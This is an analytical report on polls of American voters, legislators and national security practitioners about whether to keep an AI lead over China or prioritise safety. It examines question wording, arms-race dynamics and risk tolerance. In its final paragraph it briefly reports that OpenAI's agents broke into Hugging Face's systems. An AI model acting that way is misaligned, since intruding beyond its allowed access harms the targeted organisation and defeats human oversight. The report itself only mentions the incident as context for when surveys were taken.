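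Fox News names the rival in its question but doesn't suggest that a careful country would fall behind, so voters can choose care while assuming that America will stay ahead. The word "careful" also makes that option more appealing, since few people will say they want a dangerous technology developed carelessly.

Strategic advantage looks far more popular in one question from the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in *AI Toplines* (2026). This question put the advantage on the same side as keeping powerful AI away from enemies, and the alternative was freedom for AI developers, whom many voters don't trust. In the same poll, voters also had to choose between helping American companies develop AI quickly, which the question linked to staying ahead of foreign competitors, and having the government review advanced models for serious risks. Only 19% chose helping the companies,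 and 69% chose the review. The results differ because the two questions offered different choices, not because voters changed their minds about China.

In the same survey, support for a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's also depended heavily on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, compared with 21% when it was mandatory safety measures. People can therefore quote the survey selectively to show either that the public supports a ban or that it opposes one.

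Quinnipiac found that 30% of Americans wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until the systems' safety could be evaluated, while CBS News found very little support for stopping. The results seem to disagree because Quinnipiac's option was a conditional pause.

Fox News asked another question with the same pollsters in May 2026, this time without naming a rival, which allows a rough test of whether mentioning China changes the answer. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% of voters wanted AI regulation to put the public interest first and 19% wanted it to put innovation first. The overall split was nearly the same as in December, but the age pattern reversed. In December, when the alternative was falling behind China, voters over 65 were more likely than young voters to choose speed. In May they were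 the most protective group, with 88% choosing the public interest, compared with 66% of voters under 30.

This fits Pew's finding that older Americans care most about leading. They seem to worry more than young people about both AI and China, so mentioning a rival makes them more likely to favor faster AI development. This explanation is only plausible, because the questions also differ in other ways and small groups have large margins of error. A survey experiment that randomly chose which respondents read about China would be a much better test.

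Some of the sponsors, including the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, also campaign for limits on advanced AI. In its own survey, Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Gallup, Fox News and Quinnipiac also found majorities for caution, of 80% or more, so there is less reason to distrust the result. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, leans the other way, since its main worry has been losing the technology competition with China.

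Campaigners' summaries still deserve more suspicion than their data. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences "negligible" and says that the widest gap between the parties was 11 points, on export controls. Yet the institute's figures show a 17-point gap on the choice between a ban and no regulation, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing the ban. Majorities of both parties chose the ban, so the broad conclusion holds, but the parties agree less closely than the summary implies.

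### Wanting the lead and a slower pace

In Gallup's survey, 79% of respondents said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% preferred rules to speed. Even if the 21% who didn't call the lead important and the 20% who didn't choose rules were entirely different people, at least 59% of respondents gave both answers.

The answers are consistent, because a person can value the lead highly without putting it first. People may also doubt that safety rules would make America lose the lead. Change Research told voters only that the lead might go to China, and some probably thought it wouldn't.

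The CBS News respondents who wanted to develop AI faster than China and also wanted to slow down can be consistent too. Suppose, hypothetically, that American AI improves by 10 points a year and Chinese AI by 6. The United States could slow down to 8 and still be faster. But this works only for people who think America is improving faster than China. If China is improving by 10 points a year and America by 8, slowing down leaves America even further below China's pace. Far more Americans believe China is ahead than believe their own country is. Those who think China is ahead can still have both things they want if China slows down as well.

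There are two obvious ways to keep the lead, and Americans agree more on one than the other. One is to hold China back. Change Research's March 2025 survey found majority support for slowing Chinese AI development, even though voters disagreed about whether current policies were working. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 64% supported export controls on AI hardware and software for China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. Respondents were told that controls might hurt American companies, but not that China might retaliate, so the poll doesn't show whether people would accept a more hostile rivalry.

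The other way is to agree on limits with other countries. The AI Policy Institute found 55% of voters in favour of shared international safety standards and 26% against, after telling them about the objection that adversaries like China would carry on without restrictions. A formal safety review at home had 65% support when the objection was red tape and slower innovation. In May 2026, Fox News found that 51% of voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% preferred to act alone. About 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act alone.

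Many Americans would apparently like to keep the lead by slowing China down, which lets them keep their own safety rules. Politicians who present safety and leadership as opposites are offering a choice that many voters don't think they have to make. Those voters could be wrong. If strict rules really would give China a large advantage, people would have to give up something they say they want, and the polls are weaker evidence of what they would do then.

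### Would they vote for it?

Gallup's respondents faced no consequences for their answers, and they didn't know how much slower "more slowly" meant. One person might accept a delay of three months and another a delay of ten years, and both would count equally among the 80%. A better question would specify the delay and the risk, such as whether people would accept a six-month delay in releasing new models if it raised the chance of China taking the lead from 30% to 40%. If support fell quickly as the delay and the risk grew, the large majorities for caution would be much weaker evidence of the public's commitment to safety than they seem.

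People can also sincerely hold an opinion that doesn't affect their vote, and the midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that this is common with AI. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked the subject tenth out of eleven issues. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is sceptical of AI regulation and has a reason to stress such results, but other polling supports them. In the exit polls described by CBS News (2026), the economy was voters' most important issue, followed by the state of democracy.

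AI is a low priority for voters, but many say it affects their vote. The Cato Institute also reports that 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, as did 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. These figures are compatible with the 1%, because voters can call many issues a major factor but can choose only one as the most important. Those who said AI mattered to their vote were more likely to support the Democratic candidate. This doesn't show that AI changed their votes. CBS News reports that most Democrats were voting out of opposition to President Trump, so they would probably have voted the same way regardless.

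Even a voter who cares a lot about AI safety may not know whom to support. AP-NORC found in September that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. If the parties don't offer a clear choice between safety and speed, an election can't show which one voters prefer, and officials who put the lead ahead of safety may lose few votes even though they are going against public opinion.

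Votes on data centres come closer to a real test. Ballot measures to restrict or ban them passed in the great majority of places that held one in November, according to the Cato Institute, and 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. These voters made a binding decision that may deprive their towns of jobs and tax revenue. They also made the lead slightly harder to keep, because American AI companies need data centres to stay ahead.

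This is weak evidence of a vote for safety, though, because people can object to a nearby data centre over its use of land and electricity without having any view on dangerous AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, only 14% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. An Ohio voter could also assume that another town would take the data centre and the country would lose nothing. If enough towns reject data centres on that assumption, American developers will have less computing power than they wanted, even though those voters did not choose to fall behind China.

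## Will the public accept a more dangerous rivalry to keep the lead?

A person who won't give up safety rules to keep the lead in AI might still accept a worse relationship with China. Pollsters often ask about competing with China, but many of their questions leave out how China might react. Answers to those questions show whether people like a policy, but not how much tension with China they would accept to get it.

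### More military AI, even if it feeds an arms race

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey that did cover the danger of competing for a lead in AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. All of them first read that leading analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command.

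GovAI then split them at random into four groups. A control group read nothing more. The other groups each read one further text, and GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* gives all three in full:

- **Nationalist text.** Some military and technology leaders want the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compares China's efforts to the American atomic bomb project.
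- **War-risks text.** Both countries may rush to use military AI that they don't fully understand or control, which could cause a catastrophe involving cyber and nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warns that competition for AI superiority is the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common-humanity text.** This has the same warning about accidents, but ends with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

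Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to make sure it doesn't fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this means giving up some American advantages. The people missing from these figures were neutral or didn't know:

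| Group | Invest more in military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist text | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| War-risks text | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common-humanity text | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

In the control group, people who would risk a worse arms race outnumbered those who wouldn't by more than three to one. But about as many people would give up American advantages to avoid an arms race as would risk a worse one. GovAI describes the public as weakly agreeing with both statements.

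Many people who favoured military investment also favoured cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view on one barely predicts their view on the other. It would have been close to −1 if everyone who favoured investment had opposed cooperation, and vice versa. GovAI writes that 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured military investment, which is hard to reconcile with that correlation. About 48% of all respondents favoured investment, so if the two answers were unrelated, roughly the same share of those who favoured cooperation should have too.

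Respondents could sensibly agree with both statements, because a country can build weapons and negotiate at the same time. They may also have agreed because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them. A forced choice between the two policies would have been more informative. The poll also didn't specify what making an arms race worse would involve, so respondents had to guess whether it meant a few billion dollars of extra spending or a nuclear crisis.

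### Did any of the texts change people's minds?

GovAI says that the war-risks text reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This is probably a proportional fall in the average score, for which GovAI counted strong agreement as 2 and strong disagreement as −2. It can't be a fall of 27 percentage points, because the share who agreed fell by only three points and the share who disagreed rose by six. Leaving out people who didn't know, the average was about 0.62 in the control group and 0.43 after the war-risks text, a fall of about 31% rather than 27%. GovAI's tables on the experiment don't include the calculation.

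People who read this text were also slightly more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports a correlation of −0.12 in this group, which is still weak.

The effect may not be real. The common-humanity text contains the same paragraph about accidents word for word, yet it left support for military investment as high as in the control group. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war explains the difference. But three texts and two statements make six comparisons, and if each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be roughly one in four.

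The nationalist text didn't raise support for military investment. But GovAI had already told every respondent, including the control group, that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment tested only whether further arguments matter to people who have just heard about a race. Testing whether the race framing itself affects the public would require a group that hadn't been told about one.

The data are also old. They date from 2018, before ChatGPT and the sweeping US chip controls on China. Respondents were imagining much weaker AI than today's. Opinion could have moved either way since then, because people now have more reason to fear both the technology and China.

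### Weapons that other countries build first

Newer evidence suggests that many people's answers depend on what the rival does. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked Americans whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% were in favour and 48% against. When Gallup asked people to consider other nations developing these weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against.

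In a survey of 3,128 adults, the share who strongly supported AI weapons roughly doubled, to 25%, if other nations were building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The headline names China, but Vigers and Lall refer to other nations in general.

Assuming that hardly anyone moved the other way, these figures divide Americans into three main groups. About 39% want the weapons whatever other countries do, about 32% oppose them whatever other countries do, and about 14% want them only if another country goes first. Although the last group is the smallest of the three, it determines which side is larger.

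This is evidence that people want to keep up, which isn't the same as wanting a lead. Someone who would build a weapon only after a rival had built it is trying not to fall behind, which is also what GovAI's statement was about. A person could accept an arms race to stay level with China and still think that getting ahead isn't worth any extra danger.

The difference matters less if people think the rival has already started developing AI weapons. Vigers and Lall report that 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, so a foreign AI weapon wasn't very hypothetical to them. Yet 48% opposed American AI weapons when Gallup first asked. Many people therefore either hadn't connected the two subjects or didn't think more weapons were the answer. The public was also split on whether AI would make risks to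 national security better (37%) or worse (41%).

Gallup asked Americans what they would do if other countries moved first, but apparently didn't ask how they thought other countries would respond to America moving first. People who change their minds when a rival arms might expect the rival's citizens to react the same way when America arms. A pollster could test whether reminding people of that reaction lowers support.

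### Banning chip sales to China

Keeping AI chips from China is popular. In May 2026 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters for American Compass, a think tank that campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. In the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), 58% wanted to ban the sale of any AI chips to China, 33% would allow sales of only the less advanced ones and 9% would allow sales of the most advanced ones. Support for a total ban rose steadily with age, from 39% of Generation Z to 72% of people born in 1945 or earlier, though only 43 respondents were that old.

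Another poll, by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), found a similar result. In its *Export Control Toplines* (2026), 64% of 1,023 likely voters put restricting sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security" ahead of helping American companies sell more technology, and 25% chose helping the companies. Democrats and Republicans barely differed. The wording increased support for restrictions, because few people will oppose a restriction after hearing that it is needed for national security.

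Neither organisation told respondents that China might retaliate. American Compass described both sides' arguments at some length, but these were about who would win the Chinese market and how far ahead the United States would stay. It also told people that America was "far ahead of China" in AI chips, which makes defending a lead look safer than it might be.

AIPI also asked about the MATCH Act, a bill that would make companies in allied countries follow American rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Of the voters polled, 63% supported it, 14% opposed it and almost a quarter weren't sure. Support was 77% among Republicans and 59% among Democrats. Such a law could anger allies as well as China, but the poll's description of the bill mentioned neither risk.

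People who support a ban don't necessarily want a more hostile relationship. When President Trump was about to visit Beijing, American Compass asked voters whether he should seek a deal to increase economic cooperation or take a hard line that would separate the two economies further. They chose the deal by 66% to 12%. The voters American Compass calls China hawks, who see China as a rival or adversary and oppose both Chinese investment and chip sales, also chose the deal, by 55% to 24%.

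At least 24% of voters must have wanted both a total chip ban and more economic cooperation, since 58% and 66% add up to 124%. They may think chips are a special case and trade in everything else can grow, but China might not agree to that. It would be useful to know whether these voters would keep the ban if it prevented the deal, or if China responded by withholding minerals that American factories need.

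American Compass asked voters who opposed at least some chip exports which of three arguments for restrictions was most compelling. Among those who wanted a total ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous technology, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and only 17% chose the argument that America is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. In the whole sample, half of voters said that winning the AI race was very or somewhat important (the summary gives 54%, but the figures in the chart add up to 50%), and a quarter said that AI isn't a race.

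Most supporters of a ban worry mainly about what the Chinese government would do with the chips, so they would probably still want to keep them from China even if the lead were secure. Someone with that worry might accept a lot of tension because of it, rather than to keep the lead.

### Paying to resist a rival

The best evidence that people will accept some economic cost comes from outside the United States. Singer's (2024) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security*, examines how the public reacts to technology and security in Britain, Taiwan and Israel. He concludes that people "double-down in their willingness to bear economic costs" when they face technological competition from an adversary.

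That conclusion concerns Taiwan, whose chip industry gives it some protection because other countries would suffer if a war shut its factories. Singer studied how citizens weigh the sacrifices needed to keep such a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that others can't easily replace. A threat to the chokepoint made people more willing to make those sacrifices.

Singer asked people in Britain whether the government should buy surveillance cameras from a British company or a foreign one. He planned for 1,600 respondents and randomly varied whether the foreign company was American or Chinese, and whether its cameras cost the same as the British ones or half as much. This design is much better than asking whether people worry about Chinese technology, because turning down the half-price cameras means spending more money. Singer concludes that the public follows "friendshoring" logic, preferring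 to buy technology from friendly countries.

These results are weak evidence about American opinion on the AI race. Taiwan faces a threat of invasion, so its citizens may see the chip industry as a matter of survival, while most Americans don't depend on an AI lead in that way. Singer's work also deals with economic costs. A person might pay twice as much for a camera and still refuse to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of war, because the extra price is limited and the damage from a war might not be.

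### Acting alone or with other countries

Someone who fears a worse rivalry should usually want governments to agree on rules. In Fox News' May 2026 poll, voters favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries by 51% to 49%, a gap well within the three-point margin of error. Balara reports that voters aged 65 and over favoured coordination by 54% to 45%, while voters under 30 were almost evenly split.

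Older Americans care most about leading in AI and most strongly support banning chip sales. Surprisingly, they are also, if anything, slightly more willing than young people to make rules with other countries. Wanting to be ahead of China apparently doesn't mean wanting to act alone. The age difference in willingness to make joint rules is small, though, and could be due to chance.

The question also doesn't mention China. A voter could support coordinating with Britain and Japan but oppose any cooperation with China, or could prefer that their country act alone because they want stricter rules than other countries would accept. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the public would accept more tension.

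More specific proposals for cooperation get more support. Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports University of Maryland surveys in competitive states and congressional districts. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the United States to work with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs and another to ban weapons that can fire on targets without a direct human command. Fox News had people choose between cooperation and independence, but many Americans like both. A treaty on a particular danger doesn't sound like giving up independence, even though any treaty limits what a country may do.

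### Striking a rival's AI project

The most extreme form of tension is war, and there is very weak evidence on whether people would start one over AI. *mikko's shortform*, published on LessWrong, an internet forum where many users discuss AI risk, reports two randomised experiments with 39 and 40 people in the United States. In the second, participants imagined being president and decided whether to launch a pre-emptive military strike on China after a Chinese AI breakthrough. Ninety percent of the conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20% of the liberals.

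Those percentages are less precise than they sound. The post doesn't give the group sizes, but if half of the 40 participants read the scenario and the two political groups were the same size, 90% would be nine people and 20% would be two. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but the real gap could easily be half as wide, and nothing suggests the participants were typical Americans.

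*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a similar pilot study with 42 people from a LessWrong Telegram channel. About half read a crisis scenario, and 38% of those, or about eight people, authorised a strike.

The pilot's scenario strongly favours a strike. China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and within days or weeks China will give it control of the country's systems, including the military. No further reliable intelligence is coming, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike with all available capabilities. The scenario never mentions that China has nuclear weapons or might strike back. Most of the readers still refused to strike, though people who spend their time on LessWrong have probably thought about such crises more than most.

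In the pilot, people who had read the scenario gave higher odds of later cooperation between the United States and China, for example 28% instead of 23% for mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres. But mikko found that the scenario had no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. Conservatives and liberals both strongly supported international cooperation, though they disagreed sharply about the strike. A commenter objected that agreement about AI isn't surprising, because people would probably agree that no country should have sole control over anything.

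If a proper survey found the same thing, it would mean support for cooperation does little to prevent an attack in a crisis. A person can sincerely prefer a joint international project to a race and still order an attack when they believe the race is about to end badly.

### How conditional support can feed an arms race

In these studies, people are more willing to accept danger when they think a rival is moving against them. None of the pollsters asked respondents whether they would accept a stated amount of extra danger for a bigger lead, so there is much better evidence that people will accept tension to stay level with a rival than that they will accept it to get ahead.

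That sounds reassuring, since a public that only wants to keep up shouldn't start a race. Unfortunately, two such publics can still end up in one. Imagine that citizens in two countries would all most like a world where neither side builds AI weapons, and would least like a world where only the other side has them. They might give the outcomes these invented scores:

| | The rival doesn't build | The rival builds |
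|---|---|---|
| **We don't build** | 3 | 0 |
| **We build** | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. People should hold back if they are sure the rival won't build, because 3 is better than 2, and build if they are sure it will, because 1 is better than 0. When they aren't sure, the better choice depends on *p*, their estimate of the chance that the rival builds. Holding back is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) on average and building is worth 2 × (1 − *p*) + *p*, so building is better whenever *p* is above one half.

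If people see a 30% chance that the rival will build, holding back has an expected score of 2.1 and building has 1.7. At 60%, holding back has 1.2 and building has 1.4. People are no more aggressive in the second case, and they would still prefer that nobody had the weapons. But they face a security dilemma. If both publics put the chance at 60%, both support building, and each country scores 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

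Large majorities of Americans in both parties would ban weapons that fire without a human command, but more Americans support than oppose building AI weapons if other countries do it first. In 2018 GovAI also found that the average respondent saw a 60% chance that a US-China arms race would affect large numbers of people in the United States.

Politicians can raise *p* just by saying that the rival is ahead. Singer points to the "missile gap", the belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it. Singer writes that both Eisenhower and Kennedy proposed larger defence budgets than the military needed, largely because of public pressure to close the gap. The United States actually had more of these missiles than the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders could still see the extra American spending.

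Better defences may not calm people down either. Jervis thought that the security dilemma weakens when defence has the advantage, but Singer found that Israelis still responded hawkishly to threats even when Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, protected them from physical harm. If Americans are similar, strong defences against AI cyberattacks would reduce the damage from an attack more than they would reduce the demand for a tough response.

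Voters can also discourage a government from arming. Singer notes that British voters discouraged theirs from stockpiling defences against Germany in the mid-1930s, because they worried about the economic cost and doubted the need for collective security. They were too slow to believe in a real threat, and Americans made the opposite mistake in 1960 by believing too quickly in a false one. Conditional support can therefore be misplaced if the public is wrong about the rival, and many Americans believe that China is ahead in AI although comparisons of the models put the United States slightly in front.

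## What do officials and security practitioners say?

In the largest recent survey of American security practitioners, most expect AI to increase the risk of escalation with China. They disagree about whether to put speed or safety first, and most want arms control for AI weapons even though they have little faith in international coordination. It is harder to say how much tension they would accept for a lead in AI, because the surveys mostly cover related subjects, such as regulation, autonomous weapons and the risk of a catastrophe.

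### Who took part

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, invited 350 people to its survey between April and July 2026, and 111 completed it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 87% of respondents had worked for the US government or still did, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had served in the Defense Department and 36% in the State Department. Mauro (2026) writes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the group included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council.

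IST recruited these people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so they aren't a random sample. Of those surveyed, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the survey may overrepresent people especially interested in AI's risks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences in the results mean very little.

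### Most expect AI to make a clash more likely

In IST's survey, 54% said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% said it would reduce the risk, and 27% were uncertain. Another 12% gave their own answer, generally that the effect depends on factors such as how countries use AI and which country is ahead.

Some of the 54% who see a danger in AI may not see any danger in racing. Someone can expect AI to make a clash more likely and still think a bigger American lead would make one less likely, because China would be too weak to risk it.

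Many of the dangers practitioners describe come from haste and error. Among military concerns, 62% ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command in their top three. The 42 people who answered IST's questions on nuclear weapons most feared an accident, such as a false AI warning during a crisis that leads to a nuclear launch. A country ahead in AI runs these risks too, and may run them earlier because it has the systems first.

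Practitioners also worry about falling behind. The risk that an adversary's AI would erode American technological superiority had the third-highest score among the military risks, after the speed of decisions and weapons that kill without human approval. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 57% expected AI to shift the balance toward attackers. That is a concern because Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack had the advantage.

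A second group of experts is similarly worried. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, which received 362 responses. These experts thought that the risks of military AI, including loss of control, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions, make conflict between great powers more likely. Only 12% of those who gave their sector worked for a national government, so the survey is weak evidence of what officials think, but it does suggest that IST's respondents aren't unusually pessimistic.

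Local officials often have no view. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) surveyed 524 of them in 2022 and 504 in 2023. On international conflicts, 26% answered "don't know", and 24% did so on war between great powers. About the same share of IST's national security practitioners were uncertain about escalation with China, so unfamiliarity with foreign policy may not fully explain the local officials' answers. The questions differ too much to say which group is less sure.

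### Speed or safety?

IST asked practitioners how to balance the speed of AI development against safety. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 38% wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. They describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but the three-point gap is only three or four of the 111 respondents. The gap is wider among those with strong preferences, as 12% strongly prioritised safety and only 2% strongly prioritised speed.

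The practitioners were also unenthusiastic about the kind of AI that some people in Washington want to race for. When IST asked which type of system to prioritise, 10% chose highly autonomous general-purpose systems, which are close to what most people mean by AGI. In 2024 a congressional commission urged the United States to race to acquire AGI. Respondents preferred systems that were narrower, less autonomous or both.

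Hatz and colleagues found that local officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, though it differed by party. Because the survey only compares responses from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it can't separate the effect of the release, which is the obvious explanation, from that of everything else that happened that year.

Most state legislators' offices that answered a survey in December 2021 already favoured regulating AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices took part. Of these, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI than to wait. Asked to choose between two views, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously, while the rest thought the risks wouldn't be too hard to address. Democrats (76%)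 and Republicans (70%) differed little on this question. However, only about 2% of those emailed responded, and legislators who care about AI were probably more likely to reply.

Support for regulation at this level shows little about willingness to give up a lead. A town councillor who wants rules for the software that screens job applicants probably isn't thinking about China, and the rules might not slow frontier AI development at all.

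### How much catastrophe is a lead worth?

IST tried to measure how much danger practitioners would accept. It took the idea from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and decide whether to go ahead.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked two separate questions. One was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. The other was what chance of a catastrophe society should tolerate for the sake of the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. Respondents chose from ranges of probability, such as 1% to under 5%. Fifty-six people gave a concrete answer to both questions, and IST checked which of their two answers was higher:

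| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The first two rows add up to 61%, which IST presents as the share who put the risk at or above the level they find acceptable. But a person who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4% gives the same range for both, even though the risk is within their limit. Only 45% clearly put the risk above their limit, so the figures don't support the statement by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their own threshold. The comparison also leaves out about half the sample, so the 34 people who make up the 61% are 31% of everyone who took part.

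According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at IST's launch event for the survey that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But the median respondent put the chance at 33%.

Someone who thinks the risk from AI is higher than they would accept doesn't necessarily want to give up the race. The first question covers every catastrophe that AI might cause, whoever builds the system. Suppose someone would accept a risk of up to 5%, and thinks the risk is 6% if the United States leads and 8% if China does. Both estimates exceed their limit, but they should still want the United States to lead. To identify people who would give up the lead, IST would have had to ask how much they thought the risk would fall if the United States slowed down.

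The limits that people chose are more informative. The largest group, 35%, set theirs below 1%, while 26% set theirs at 5% or higher and 24% were too uncertain to give one. Twelve percent of all respondents set a limit of 20% or higher. A 20% chance of killing at least 10 million people means at least two million expected deaths. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, and a few practitioners seem willing to accept something like that, though nearly three times as many wouldn't accept even 1%.

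The question was about catastrophe, which overlaps only partly with international tension. Some respondents may have counted a nuclear war triggered by a faulty AI warning. A trade war or a non-lethal cyberattack on a data centre wouldn't count, so a person with a limit below 1% might still accept either.

### Wanting arms control without expecting much from it

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 61% of practitioners wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed and 17% were uncertain. Another 14 people gave their own answer, and most of them would support agreements under some conditions.

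Practitioners rated international coordination last among ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, with 44% rating it as effective. Testing and evaluation of models came first, at 74% or 79% (IST gives both figures).

These views are compatible. Some practitioners doubted that anyone could design or enforce a good agreement, but a person can think an agreement is worth seeking even if it will probably fail. The low rating is also about catastrophic risk from AI. An agreement between governments might make the two countries less suspicious of each other even if it does little about an AI system that its developers can't control.

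CFR's experts were pessimistic too. More than 80% scored the expected coherence of AI governance in 2035 below 50 out of 100, according to Brandt and Segal. The experts thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely starting point for a binding agreement among many countries, and 53% expected a conflict between the two to fragment governance. If they are right, a government that accepts more tension for a lead also damages its best chance of an agreement to limit AI, and it should weigh that against the benefits of the lead.

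Practitioners disagreed in their written answers to IST about whether to accept international tension for a lead in AI. Some stressed winning the competition, while others would move resources to arms control even if that meant less capable AI. One wrote that "preventing a conflict is orders of magnitude cheaper than fighting one". A vocal minority saw American primacy as the real opportunity. These comments show that people with government experience hold both positions, but they are poor evidence of how common each one is.

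### Autonomous weapons and party

In one question, Jacobson and colleagues told state legislators that lethal autonomous weapons could improve national security and keep service members out of danger, but that some people worry the weapons could be dangerous or "lead to a reckless arms race". In response, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said the risks outweighed the benefits.

Republicans were overrepresented in the sample. If the parties had responded in proportion to their real numbers, about 45% of legislators would have said that the risks were greater than the benefits. Not all of them opposed the weapons, because one possible answer was that the risks outweigh the benefits and the weapons need careful management or regulation.

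Democrats and Republicans were also far apart on police use of AI, but party mattered much less on some other subjects. They had nearly the same view of self-driving cars, for example. In a statistical analysis of 91 legislators' answers to 12 questions, Jacobson and colleagues found that preferences for ethics over innovation had little to do with party. One of the questions was whether it was more pressing to keep the United States the global leader in AI or to make sure that AI respects human rights.

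So a legislator's willingness to risk an arms race may depend more on their general attitude to defence than on their beliefs about AI. If so, learning more about AI might not change that willingness. But the survey predates ChatGPT and the October 2022 chip controls, and state legislators don't make defence policy.

### Are officials more willing to take risks than the public?

Pollsters have asked officials and the public about similar subjects, but seldom in the same words:

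| Subject | Officials or practitioners | Public | Main difference between the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or safety | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: 32% safety, 29% speed, 38% balanced | Gallup, 2025: 80% rules, 9% speed | Gallup didn't offer a balanced option |
| Autonomous weapons | Jacobson and colleagues: 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans say the risks outweigh the benefits | Gallup, 2025: 48% against developing them, or 32% if other nations do so first | Legislators compared risks with benefits, while the public was for or against |
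| International agreements | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: 61% for arms control on AI weapons, 10% against | AI Policy Institute, 2026: 55% for shared safety standards, 26% against | The public heard the objection that adversaries would carry on regardless |

Practitioners do look less cautious than the public about speed and safety, and the balanced option in their survey probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if everyone who chose balance had picked safety instead, 70% would have favoured safety, still below the 80% in Gallup's poll of the public. And 29% of practitioners favoured speed even though they could choose a compromise, compared with 9% of the public in Gallup's poll and about 20% in Fox News' December 2025 poll, neither of which offered one. The difference from the Fox News poll could partly be chance, and Gallup asked specifically about rules, so this evidence is only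 suggestive.

Timing may also make the two groups look more different than they are. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public polls from September 2026, which found strong support for caution, came afterwards. Practitioners might also have been more cautious if surveyed in September.

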